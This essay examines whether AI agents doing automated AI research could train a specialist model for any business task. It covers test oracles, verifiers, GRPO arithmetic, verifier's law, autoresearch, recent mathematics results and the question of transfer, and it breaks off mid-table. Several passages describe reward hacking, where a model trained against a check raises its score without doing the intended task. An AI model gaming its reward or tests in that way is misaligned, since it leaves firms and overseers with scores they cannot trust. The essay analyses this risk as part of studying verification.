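# Can automated AI research train a model for any business task? Automatic checks and the automation of knowledge work

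## Oracles, tests and how a model is trained against them

In automated AI research, AI agents do the work of machine learning researchers and engineers: they write training code, run experiments, read the results and choose what to try next. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a terminal, files and web search. Agents already write software and train other models, and they do best where a program can check the result. The practical question is whether a firm could give an agent any task and get back a model that can do it.

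Suppose the firm wants to sort incoming support tickets into the right queue, or forecast next month's demand for each product, or review supplier contracts for clauses it should not sign. In each case the agent has to deliver a specialist model, meaning a model trained to do one stated task well. For that it needs:

- a definition of success ("the right queue" sounds clear until a customer complains about a late parcel and a double charge in the same message)
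- data, such as old tickets with the queue each one ended up in, sales records, or contracts with the lawyers' notes on them
- a training method that suits the data; a demand forecaster may be a small statistical model, while a contract reviewer would probably start from a language model
- a measurement on a held-out test set, which is data that the agent keeps away from training and uses only to score the finished model (if test data leak into training, which researchers call contamination, the score comes out too high)
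- upkeep, because products, customers and laws change after the model goes into service.

Writing the training code is the part closest to what agents already do well. Defining success and measuring it are harder, because both require a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. A verifier is any procedure that does this by giving an output a score or verdict. An oracle is a verifier whose verdict people take as correct, such as a proof checker or a trusted test suite. A task is verifiable if its result can be checked automatically, cheaply and with little dispute. It is open-ended if no agreed automatic check exists and judging the result takes expertise or time. Ticket sorting is fairly close to verifiable. Demand forecasting is too, but the actual sales figure arrives a month late and understates demand for any product that sold out. Contract review is mostly open-ended.

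### The oracle problem

The word "oracle" comes from software testing, where a tester who runs a program on some input needs a way to tell whether the output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to work William Howden published in 1978. In a 1981 passage reproduced by the software-testing site DevelopSense, Howden described it as an "external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness". It could be a table, values worked out by hand, a simulation, or just an informal description of the design.

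*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. A tester runs it on 1900 and it returns "false". To know that this is right, the tester needs the calendar rule that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The oracle problem is that for most real programs, nobody knows the right output in advance, and working it out by hand takes a lot of effort.

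Testers have several partial ways to decide whether a program's output is correct. They can write a formal specification and check the output against it. They can derive an oracle from something they already have, such as an earlier version of the program. They can also look for behavior that is wrong in nearly any program, such as a crash. When no automatic oracle exists, a person has to check the output. Barr and colleagues describe this case as the normal one in industrial testing, but only 56 of the 694 publications on test oracles they collected, dating from 1978 to 2012, dealt with it.

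They also call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general no test oracle is both, so it will accept some bad work, reject some good work, or both. These errors cost a firm different amounts. For example, a contract reviewer that misses a bad clause costs more than one that flags a harmless clause for a lawyer to read.

Language models can now write tests, but this solves less of the oracle problem than it seems to, because the hard part of a test is still the expected output. For *Nexus* (2025), researchers had a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, write tests from plain-language descriptions of programs, then examined the faulty tests by hand. On the HumanEval benchmark, 89% of the faults were in the expected output and 11% in the input, and the split was similar on the other benchmarks. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven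 Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) found that two small models (of 7 and 9 billion parameters) proposed the right output 28% to 59% of the time, counting only inputs on which every accepted reference program agreed. Stronger models will do better, so these rates matter less than the concentration of errors in the expected output.

A further problem for a model that writes tests from existing code is that the code may be wrong. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which tests generated from faulty code caught about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise. Such tests record what the program does, including its faults. Mughal and Bilal therefore suggest asking what evidence one would use to defend the verdict of any model-made oracle. Just over half of the studies they reviewed used no specification.

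The same question applies to business tasks. Someone defending the verdict on the ticket sorter would point to the queue that staff chose last year. If staff routinely sent refund requests to the wrong team, a model that agrees with them 98% of the time has learned to do the same.

### The loop a coding agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works. A program called the harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a shell command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model replies with a final message.

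Anthropic gives a small worked case in the documentation for its own agent, Claude Code. The user asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file of a program. The session then runs as follows:

1. The agent runs the test suite, and three tests fail.
2. It reads the source file and the test file.
3. It edits the source file and runs the tests again. All three pass.
4. It sends the user a short message to that effect, and the loop ends.

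Between steps 1 and 3, the verifier's failure messages go into the prompt that the model uses to write its edit. The session does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

The loop itself doesn't require the tests to pass, either. It stops when the model requests no more tools, or when the session reaches a limit the user has set on turns or spending. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* leaves the last check to the person who wrote the prompt. It also recommends writing down that person's manual checks so the agent can run them, and says this works better the more quantitative the checks are.

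An agent that builds a model works in the same loop, but its verifier is slower and gives less information. The command it runs is now a training run, which can take hours and produces a score on held-out examples. Unlike an error message with a line number, a score of 81% does not show where the problem is.

### What a verifier is for

People use the same test suite or score for different purposes, and how good it has to be depends on the purpose.

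One use of a verifier is to filter many attempts. A model can write fifty programs with little computing time, and the verifier picks one. CodeT, a method that *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026) describes, has a model write both the candidate programs and the tests, and ranks the programs by how they agree when run. SelfCodeAlign uses a filter to make training data. A model writes answers along with tests, a sandbox runs them, and only the passing examples go into the training set. A filter can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, as long as it ranks better attempts above worse ones more often than chance would.

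Acceptance is more demanding, because the firm needs evidence to decide whether to put the finished work into service. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) separates tests that improve a program from tests that support a release decision, and examines when the release tests are independent of the agent that wrote the program. If the agent has revised its work until it passed a particular set of tests, passing them is weak evidence about anything else. Models are evaluated on held-out test sets for the same reason.

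After release, a verifier can be used to monitor the model. The ticket sorter's accuracy can fall when customers write about a new product or have a new kind of complaint. These new tickets have no answer key, but the firm can have staff label a small sample each week, or count how often staff move a ticket out of the queue the model chose. Both methods take staff time for as long as the model runs.

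The remaining use is as a training signal, where the verdict changes the model's weights. This use demands the most of a verifier, because training may run it millions of times and reinforces whatever it accepts, including mistakes. A model can then raise its score without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. "Verifier's law", proposed by the AI researcher Jason Wei, is also about this use. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, he claims that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

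### Training on examples

Most specialist language models start as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. All training after that is called post-training. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, which uses pairs of an input and the desired output, here a ticket and the name of the right queue.

1. The training program shows the model the ticket.
2. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one.
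3. The program looks up which token comes next in the wanted output and adjusts the weights so that this token becomes slightly more probable.
4. It repeats this for each token of the output and for each pair in the data, often several times over.

Supervised fine-tuning uses no verifier. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, puts several training methods into one formula, in which each example has a coefficient that sets how strongly it affects the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1, so a pair with the wrong queue counts as much as a correct pair. The model can therefore only be as good as the people or programs that made the pairs.

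Rejection sampling fine-tuning is a small variation on supervised fine-tuning that adds a verifier. The model writes the outputs itself, the verifier discards the incorrect ones, and the training program fine-tunes the model on the rest. The model learns from its successes but isn't trained to avoid its failures.

### Training on verdicts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the failures as well. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. Earlier methods had trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. *Tulu 3* replaced this model with a function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists domains that have such functions: mathematics, code with unit tests, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database,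 and games with a winner. Ticket sorting would qualify if it had a trusted set of labels, but for contract review someone would have to build the function first.

The verdicts have to become changes in the weights somehow, and a widely used rule for this is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* introduced it, at first with a trained reward model in the place where a checker now usually stands. For each problem:

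1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ from one another.
4. It adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive result become more probable and attempts with a negative result less so, in proportion to the size of the result.

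Take eight attempts of which two pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is the square root of the mean times one minus the mean, so here it is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each pass scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The two passes together weigh +3.46 and the six failures −3.46, so the scores in the group cancel out, as they always do. The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

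| Passes out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Score of a pass | Score of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare pass gets a large score, which makes sense if the model worked out the answer but less sense if it guessed. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points to this weakness. With eight ticket queues, a blind guess is right one time in eight, and when it is right, the training program would strongly reinforce whatever reasoning the model wrote before it.

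The top and bottom rows of the table matter most for a firm with a hard task. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (The formula would divide zero by zero, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator.) The same happens if all eight pass. The verdicts are correct in both cases, but the rule only works when attempts receive different rewards. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the usual training charts can look stable while this happens.

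Unanimous groups, in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, are common. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight attempts is unanimous with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1% if the model solves the problem half the time, but 66% if it solves it one time in twenty and 92% if it solves it one time in a hundred. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to Big-Math, a set of about 215,000 problems with recorded solve rates, and finds that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. In a test with sparse rewards in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), every attempt failed in about 90% of groups at the start of training.

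Larger groups help, but the number of attempts needed rises as the success rate falls. Bay and Yearick calculate that getting 95% of the signal of a very large group takes 11 attempts when the model succeeds half the time and 69 when it succeeds one time in twenty. If the model never succeeds, no number of attempts is enough. The usual solution is to fine-tune the model on examples until it passes some of the time, and then train it on verdicts. *DeepSeekMath* followed this order. Its fine-tuned model solved 46.8% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and reinforcement learning with 64 attempts per question raised that to 51.7%. A firm whose task is new to the base model would need worked examples as well as a verifier, and for contract review it would have to pay lawyers to help produce both.

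## The case that whatever can be checked will be automated

Some AI researchers and founders think that a good automatic check is the scarce part of automating a task, and that computing power will supply the rest. If they are right, a firm that pays lawyers to build such a check for contract review is in effect paying to automate it.

### Verifier's law

Wei starts from the difference in effort between doing a task and checking it, which he calls asymmetry of verification. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. A team needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any user can quickly see whether the site works. For other tasks the effort is similar, as when checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding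 out whether it is good for people would take years.

People can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough set of test cases does the same for a coding problem. This preparation matters for business tasks because few of them come with a check. For support tickets, the firm has already paid for this work, since its archive of past tickets can serve as the answer key.

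Verifier's law ties ease of training to ease of verification, and it adds a prediction that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks "verifiable" down into five properties, which fit the three example tasks to different degrees:

| Property | Ticket sorting | Demand forecasting | Contract review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good | Mostly | Yes, once sales figures arrive | Lawyers may disagree |
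| Fast: a check takes seconds | Yes, against old labels | Yes for past months, but a month's wait for new ones | No, a lawyer has to read the contract |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Only with more lawyers |
| Low noise: the score follows real quality closely | As far as staff labels are right | Less so for products that sold out | Varies with the lawyer |
| Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions | Yes, by share of tickets sorted correctly | Yes, by size of the error | Possible, but slow |

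A task that only has passes and failures can still have the last property, because averaging over many examples gives a graded score.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it includes few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. As he points out, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. His explanation of the law is more persuasive. A fast and accurate check lets a training program make many informative updates to a model's weights.

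Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, reaches a similar view from the history of software. Karpathy was a founding employee of OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla. In the 1980s, he argues, the best way to predict whether a computer would take over a job was to ask whether someone could specify the work as fixed rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. Now the question is whether a program can verify the result, because training can then search for a neural network that gets good results without anyone writing the rules. For this the model needs an environment in which it can practice, and the environment has to be:

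- resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt
- efficient, so that it can make a lot of attempts
- rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each attempt.

Wei's list has no equivalent of "resettable", which is often the hardest condition for a business to meet. An agent can replay last year's tickets any number of times, but it can't send one angry customer a thousand different replies and keep the best. Where practice is impossible, Karpathy expects AI to depend on weaker methods, such as imitating people or generalizing from other tasks, and to lag behind.

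### How a check turns computing power into skill

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model gives a good answer on 5% of tries (p = 0.05), the chance of at least one good answer in fifty tries (k = 50) is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

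| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 22% |

A good answer among the fifty attempts is useful only if the firm can find it. Without a verifier, the firm has to pick one at random and succeeds 5% of the time, compared with 92% if it had a perfect verifier.

Small errors in the verifier remove much of this gain. Suppose 50 of every thousand attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts all of them but also accepts one in ten incorrect attempts. It then accepts 95 incorrect attempts, so only 34% of the attempts it accepts are correct. If it accepted one in a hundred incorrect attempts instead, 84% would be correct. The verifier has to be more accurate when correct attempts are rarer.

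The formula also overestimates how many tasks the model will solve if some are beyond its ability. An average success rate of 5% could mean 10% on half of the tasks and zero on the others. With fifty attempts at each task, the model would then solve nearly all of the first half and none of the rest, for a total of about 50%, and more attempts would hardly raise that total.

So far the computing power has only produced answers. Training on the verdicts improves the model itself. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Automation's Asymptote*, describes reinforcement learning as a way to manufacture data, in which developers use computing power and a verifier to find the good attempts, then train the model to predict them. If this raises the success rate from 5% to 20%, the model needs only about 12 attempts to reach the same 92%, and it begins to succeed occasionally at tasks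 that were out of reach, which provides new examples to train on.

Some evidence suggests that this works at scale. Kourabi and Patel (2026), at the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. They attribute the major gains of that period to more computing power for reinforcement learning.

For some problems, the firm can skip the training because it needs only one good answer, and the method doesn't have to work on anything else. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei describes as clever guess-and-check, works on questions of this kind, such as how small a hexagon can be and still hold 11 hexagons of side one. Similarly, a delivery company planning tomorrow's routes needs only one good plan. The ticket sorter is different because it has to handle messages that nobody has written yet, and it could get a perfect score on old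 tickets by memorizing them.

### From automated research to any measurable task

In early 2026 Karpathy set a coding agent to speed up the training of a small language model and left it running for two days. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Karpathy called the system autoresearch. It gives the agent one file it may edit, one metric to improve and a time limit for each experiment. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried it on a model for internal company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments overnight.

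Karpathy drew the much wider conclusion that a swarm of agents could do this for "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". He included metrics that are inefficient to evaluate directly but have a more efficient stand-in, such as results from a smaller network.

Some critics replied that this was AutoML, a set of methods that Google, Microsoft and others had used for years to search for better model designs and settings. The objection has some force, because AutoML didn't make every measurable task automatic. But as Kahn notes, AutoML systems tend to choose their changes at random or by evolutionary rules, while an agent can read research papers and form hypotheses. Karpathy replied that neural architecture search, the AutoML method for designing models, was far weaker than autoresearch, in which a language model can write any code, learn from its earlier experiments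 and use the internet.

Applied to a business, the argument goes like this:

1. The firm names an outcome it can measure, for instance the share of tickets that staff never have to move to another queue.
2. An agent turns the measurement into a training environment, which consists of tasks, tools for doing them and a grader.
3. The agent trains a model in that environment, reads the scores, changes the data or the code, and tries again.
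4. When the score on the held-out test set is high enough, the firm puts the model into service. If the products or customers change, the agent repeats the process.

The agent needs to be good at machine learning research, but not at sorting tickets. With that one skill, it can train a specialist model for any task whose results the firm can measure. Transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that a model was not trained on, would make these models cheaper to train, but the argument does not depend on it.

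In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that agents can do the machine learning. He estimates a roughly 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Some of his evidence comes from CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of research papers using the papers' code. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. He also cites an Anthropic test in which a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made training 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

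Clark thinks AI can already automate most or all engineering but can't yet produce the radical new ideas that some research needs. Most business tasks should need only engineering, since a task like sorting tickets doesn't require a new kind of neural network.

The startup Mechanize set out to build simulated workplaces that would enable "the full automation of the economy". Its founders describe a route in *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). In their plan, the model first learns from examples, as in *DeepSeekMath*, but here the examples are records of professionals doing the job. It then practices in custom environments, where more computing power directly improves its performance on the job.

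*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the same founders, estimates how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person working without a break would need about six years to do them. The leading labs then used about a thousand times as much computing power for pretraining as DeepSeek-R1 used for reinforcement learning. Matching that amount in reinforcement learning, at the same ratio of tasks to computing power, would take about 6,000 years of tasks. The founders round this to 10,000 years, about the human effort that went into Windows Server 2008.

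Nobody could write that many tasks by hand, so the proposal is to have models copy existing software from a detailed specification, much as agents now rewrite whole programs in another language. Each copy can be checked against the original program, because the two must behave identically. But few jobs outside software have a working original to compare against.

For most other jobs, people would have to build the tasks and graders. Foody (2025), in *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine*, argues that this is worth the money because someone has to file tax returns again every year, while teaching a model to file them is a one-time expense. Foody runs Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to train AI, and he claims that reinforcement learning can "saturate any eval", meaning reach the top score on any test.

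One of his own examples complicates this. A team of 100 people looked for tasks an agent would fail, and at first everyone found some easily. Six months later, only 20 could. Mercor then gave the agent more tools and moved to tasks that take a person over ten hours, and all 100 could make it fail again. The agent had learned to do what the test measured, but the job also included work the test hadn't covered.

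A firm without a large store of worked examples may still be able to train a model. According to AI Engineer's summary, Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for sharing environments, argues that a firm that can assess answers doesn't have to supply every solution in advance. This is true if the model already succeeds sometimes. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the stronger objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect, and concludes that the need for data will slow automation without stopping it.

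Agents are also starting to design the environments. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, the model in training examines its own failures and proposes the environment for its next stage, a job researchers normally do. NVIDIA already promotes autoresearch agents as a way to build specialized agents from an open model, using reinforcement learning on "measurable domain tasks".

There is also evidence that a specialist model can be worth having. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pick out the financial documents that matter to an investor. It beat the leading general models at a fraction of the cost. But the model learned from labels made by experts at the investment firm Bridgewater, so the firm had to pay for their judgment first.

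Many of these authors sell environments, training data or chips, which are worth more if the argument is right, so their reservations are more informative than their forecasts. Erdil and colleagues concede that running a test suite is far easier than grading whether an agent has understood a customer's vague request or written maintainable code. Barnett and colleagues doubt that copying software will lead to the full automation of labor. Epoch AI, a research organization, interviewed people in the field and found that reward hacking was a top concern and that it was hard to produce more environments without losing quality.

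### The record in mathematics

Mathematics fits verifier's law better than almost anything else people do. Proof checkers such as Lean accept a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows. A failed attempt leaves nothing to undo before the next one, and the checker needs no data from the outside world.

In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The announcement was four pages long, but the formal proof, published the same day, was a Lean archive of 17 million lines (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). No person could check that much by reading it, but Lean can check it automatically.

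*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open math problems by how often papers mention them, then counts how many have been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best year had four. This is good evidence that the pace of mathematics has changed sharply, because the same count covers three decades before the AI results and, unlike a list of successes, the ranking doesn't depend on what AI labs chose to announce.

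It is weaker evidence about the cause. The models became better at many things in the same period, and a count within mathematics can't separate the effect of proof checkers from that of general ability. Separating them would require a comparison with a field that got as much effort but had no checker. Mentions also measure fame, and famous problems probably attract more attempts. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by importance, which language models judge by comparing the problems in pairs. OpenAI's October release covered 90 of those 500, so the jump doesn't seem to depend on fame alone.

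The count also leaves out failures, but the October release helps to estimate the success rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, which makes the success rate about 9%. Its very rough estimate of the computing cost is $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost the same, each success cost about $1,000 to $11,000 in total. A lab can easily afford that, provided that it can tell which attempts worked.

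However, only 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. For the others, OpenAI and its readers had to rely on ordinary mathematical checking. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier.

Both sources suggest that the models do more than search for counterexamples, which are often easy to check once found. Counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's release. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

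Even in mathematics, someone has to set up the check. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but a person still has to confirm that this statement expresses the intended problem. That can take much less work than checking the proof. One of OpenAI's proofs, about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, is 199 pages long, but its formal statement is only nine lines. Most problems don't have a formal statement yet. Left to Solve, a website where people can set their agents to work on open problems, lists 57,410 of them, of which 1,939 (about 3%) are already stated in Lean.

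A correct proof may also be worth nothing to a business. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is enthusiastic about the October results, but he writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knows of no direct practical use for any of them. He expects some uses to follow once people understand the ideas, but a firm would normally want to know the use before paying for the search.

### What the argument depends on

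The step from mathematics to any measurable business task needs several premises, and a firm or a researcher could test each of them:

- The check measures what the firm wants, and keeps doing so while a model trains against it. To test this, experts can grade a sample of the work that the check accepted, without seeing its score, both before and after training.
- The model succeeds at least occasionally before training. A few hundred attempts will show whether it does. If none of them succeeds, the firm needs worked examples or an easier version of the task.
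- Attempts are cheap and repeatable. This is easy to measure for anything that runs on stored data. If an attempt involves a real customer, or the result takes a quarter to arrive, the number of attempts may be too small for training.
- Agents can do the research without an expert to rescue them. The test is to give an agent a task it has not seen, with a metric and a budget, and compare its model with one that human engineers built on the same terms.
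- A model that scores well on old cases also does well on new ones. A firm can train on data up to some date and score the model on the months after it.
- Enough valuable work has a check, or can get one for less than the automation would save. Testing this means taking a representative sample of what people in an occupation do all week, including the parts nobody writes down, and pricing a check for each part.

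## Whether gains on checkable work carry over: the case for and against

So far the firm has had to build a check for each task and then train a model against it. It could skip both steps if training general models on code and mathematics also made them better at work that has no check. Contract review, for example, would then improve with every new model, without anyone paying lawyers to grade practice runs. This effect is called transfer, and people who study AI progress disagree about how much of it to expect.

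### One curve for every skill

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) gives the hopeful view. It is mostly about AI that builds AI, but its forecast rests on a broader claim that every capability Anthropic can measure has followed the same upward curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Favaro and Clark have not yet seen the curve flatten.

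The success figures come from real coding sessions by Anthropic's staff. The company has a Claude model read each session and count it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that caused the crash, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

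Favaro and Clark use "open-ended" for problems with no clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Such a problem can still have a good check at the end. Nobody told Claude how to find the faulty setting, but once it had, the jobs either crashed or ran. A contract reviewer gets no such signal. The 76% is therefore good evidence that agents can cope with vague instructions, which matters a lot in an office, and weaker evidence about work whose results are hard to judge. (A Claude model also did the grading, and it may have the same blind spots as the agent.)

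Code quality is more relevant, because no test suite can measure whether another engineer can understand a program and build on it. Many people at Anthropic thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though Favaro and Clark admit that their colleagues don't all agree. This is only opinion, but it comes from people who have to work with the code.

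Anthropic also tried to measure research judgment. It selected 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher took a detour, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked each to propose a next step. Another Claude model, with access to the session's outcome, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

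However, Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Suppose that the researcher chooses badly at a share q of all moments, and that the 20% also holds for the best model. The model then has the better idea in a share 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) of cases, which exceeds one half only if the researcher chooses badly more than about 68% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement, because the models faced the same moments.

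Gains can also fail to carry over within AI research. In a project that Favaro and Clark describe, agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

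Favaro and Clark acknowledge an objection to their case, that choosing which problems to work on may matter most and today's training methods may never teach it. They give two replies. First, most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so agents could speed up research a great deal without good taste in problems. Second, models may acquire taste later, as they did the ability to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles. Joke explanation is a relevant precedent because it has no automatic check. But language models learned it around 2022, before labs trained them heavily on checkable tasks, so it's better evidence that such skills come from larger models and more text than that they carry over from checkable work.

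In November 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR considered most useful. Since most benchmarks consist of tasks with a check, the estimate is little evidence of faster progress on tasks without one.

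### Why a skill might transfer

Dwarkesh Patel describes the labs' bet in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). Labs train models on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of environments. They hope the models will learn general problem solving, such as how to keep making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity.

Take an agent that trains on repairing software. To pass the tests it has to:

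- read long files and keep track of which parts depend on which
- split the job into steps and do them in a sensible order
- notice when a result contradicts what it assumed, and go back
- look things up when it lacks a fact.

A contract reviewer needs all of this too, for instance when a clause on page 3 depends on a definition on page 40. The model uses the same weights for both jobs, so a habit strengthened by training on code may also show up in contract review. But training on code won't teach the model which liability terms a given firm should refuse.

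Skills can also improve together without any transfer. Training a base model on more text with more computing power makes it better at most tasks. Or a lab may train each skill separately, buying graded contracts and graded tax returns in the same year. Either would produce the parallel curves that Favaro and Clark report, but the cause matters to a firm. Contract review should keep improving even without training aimed at it if the curves come from transfer or better base models. If they come from separate training, it improves only when a lab decides that contracts are worth the money, and the lab may never see contracts like the firm's.

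People outside a lab have trouble telling these explanations apart. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 Asterisk exchange between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Cotra asks how well training on games and simulated environments transfers to messier tasks such as booking flights or making money. She says no good benchmark exists for this, because a test of transfer has to use tasks the model hasn't trained on, and outsiders don't know which tasks those are.

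In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that labs build economically valuable skills into their models one by one because they expect the models to generalize poorly and to learn little on the job. But labs might do this even if models could learn on the job, because teaching a model to use a browser once in training is more efficient than teaching it again for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools, but thinks that people underestimate how much of most jobs depends on skills specific to one company. The ticket sorter needs both kinds of skill. It has to read email well, which is useful at any firm, and send complaints about engraved items to the workshop, which may be a rule at only one.

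### A separate curve for work without a check

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, attributes the recent leaps to a narrower cause in an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He says reasoning models improved so much at mathematics and coding because they could train against an automatic check, which almost nothing else has. An AI that learned to run a cafe this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Ord adds that there is little theory about how an AI would become superhuman at such skills.

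If so, performance on hard-to-check tasks may follow a separate curve, which could level off lower. The training methods give some reason to expect this. A model trained on worked examples reaches only about the level of the people who wrote them, while a model trained on the verdicts of an automatic check can keep improving as long as the check scores better attempts above worse ones.

At first sight, Anthropic's figures for softer skills contradict this, because those skills have risen steeply too. But a curve that will level off looks much like one that won't until it gets fairly close to its ceiling. Suppose two skills both start at a score of 2, and each grows in proportion to its current score and to the fraction of its ceiling still left to climb. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 60:

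| Period | Score with a ceiling of 100 | Score with a ceiling of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
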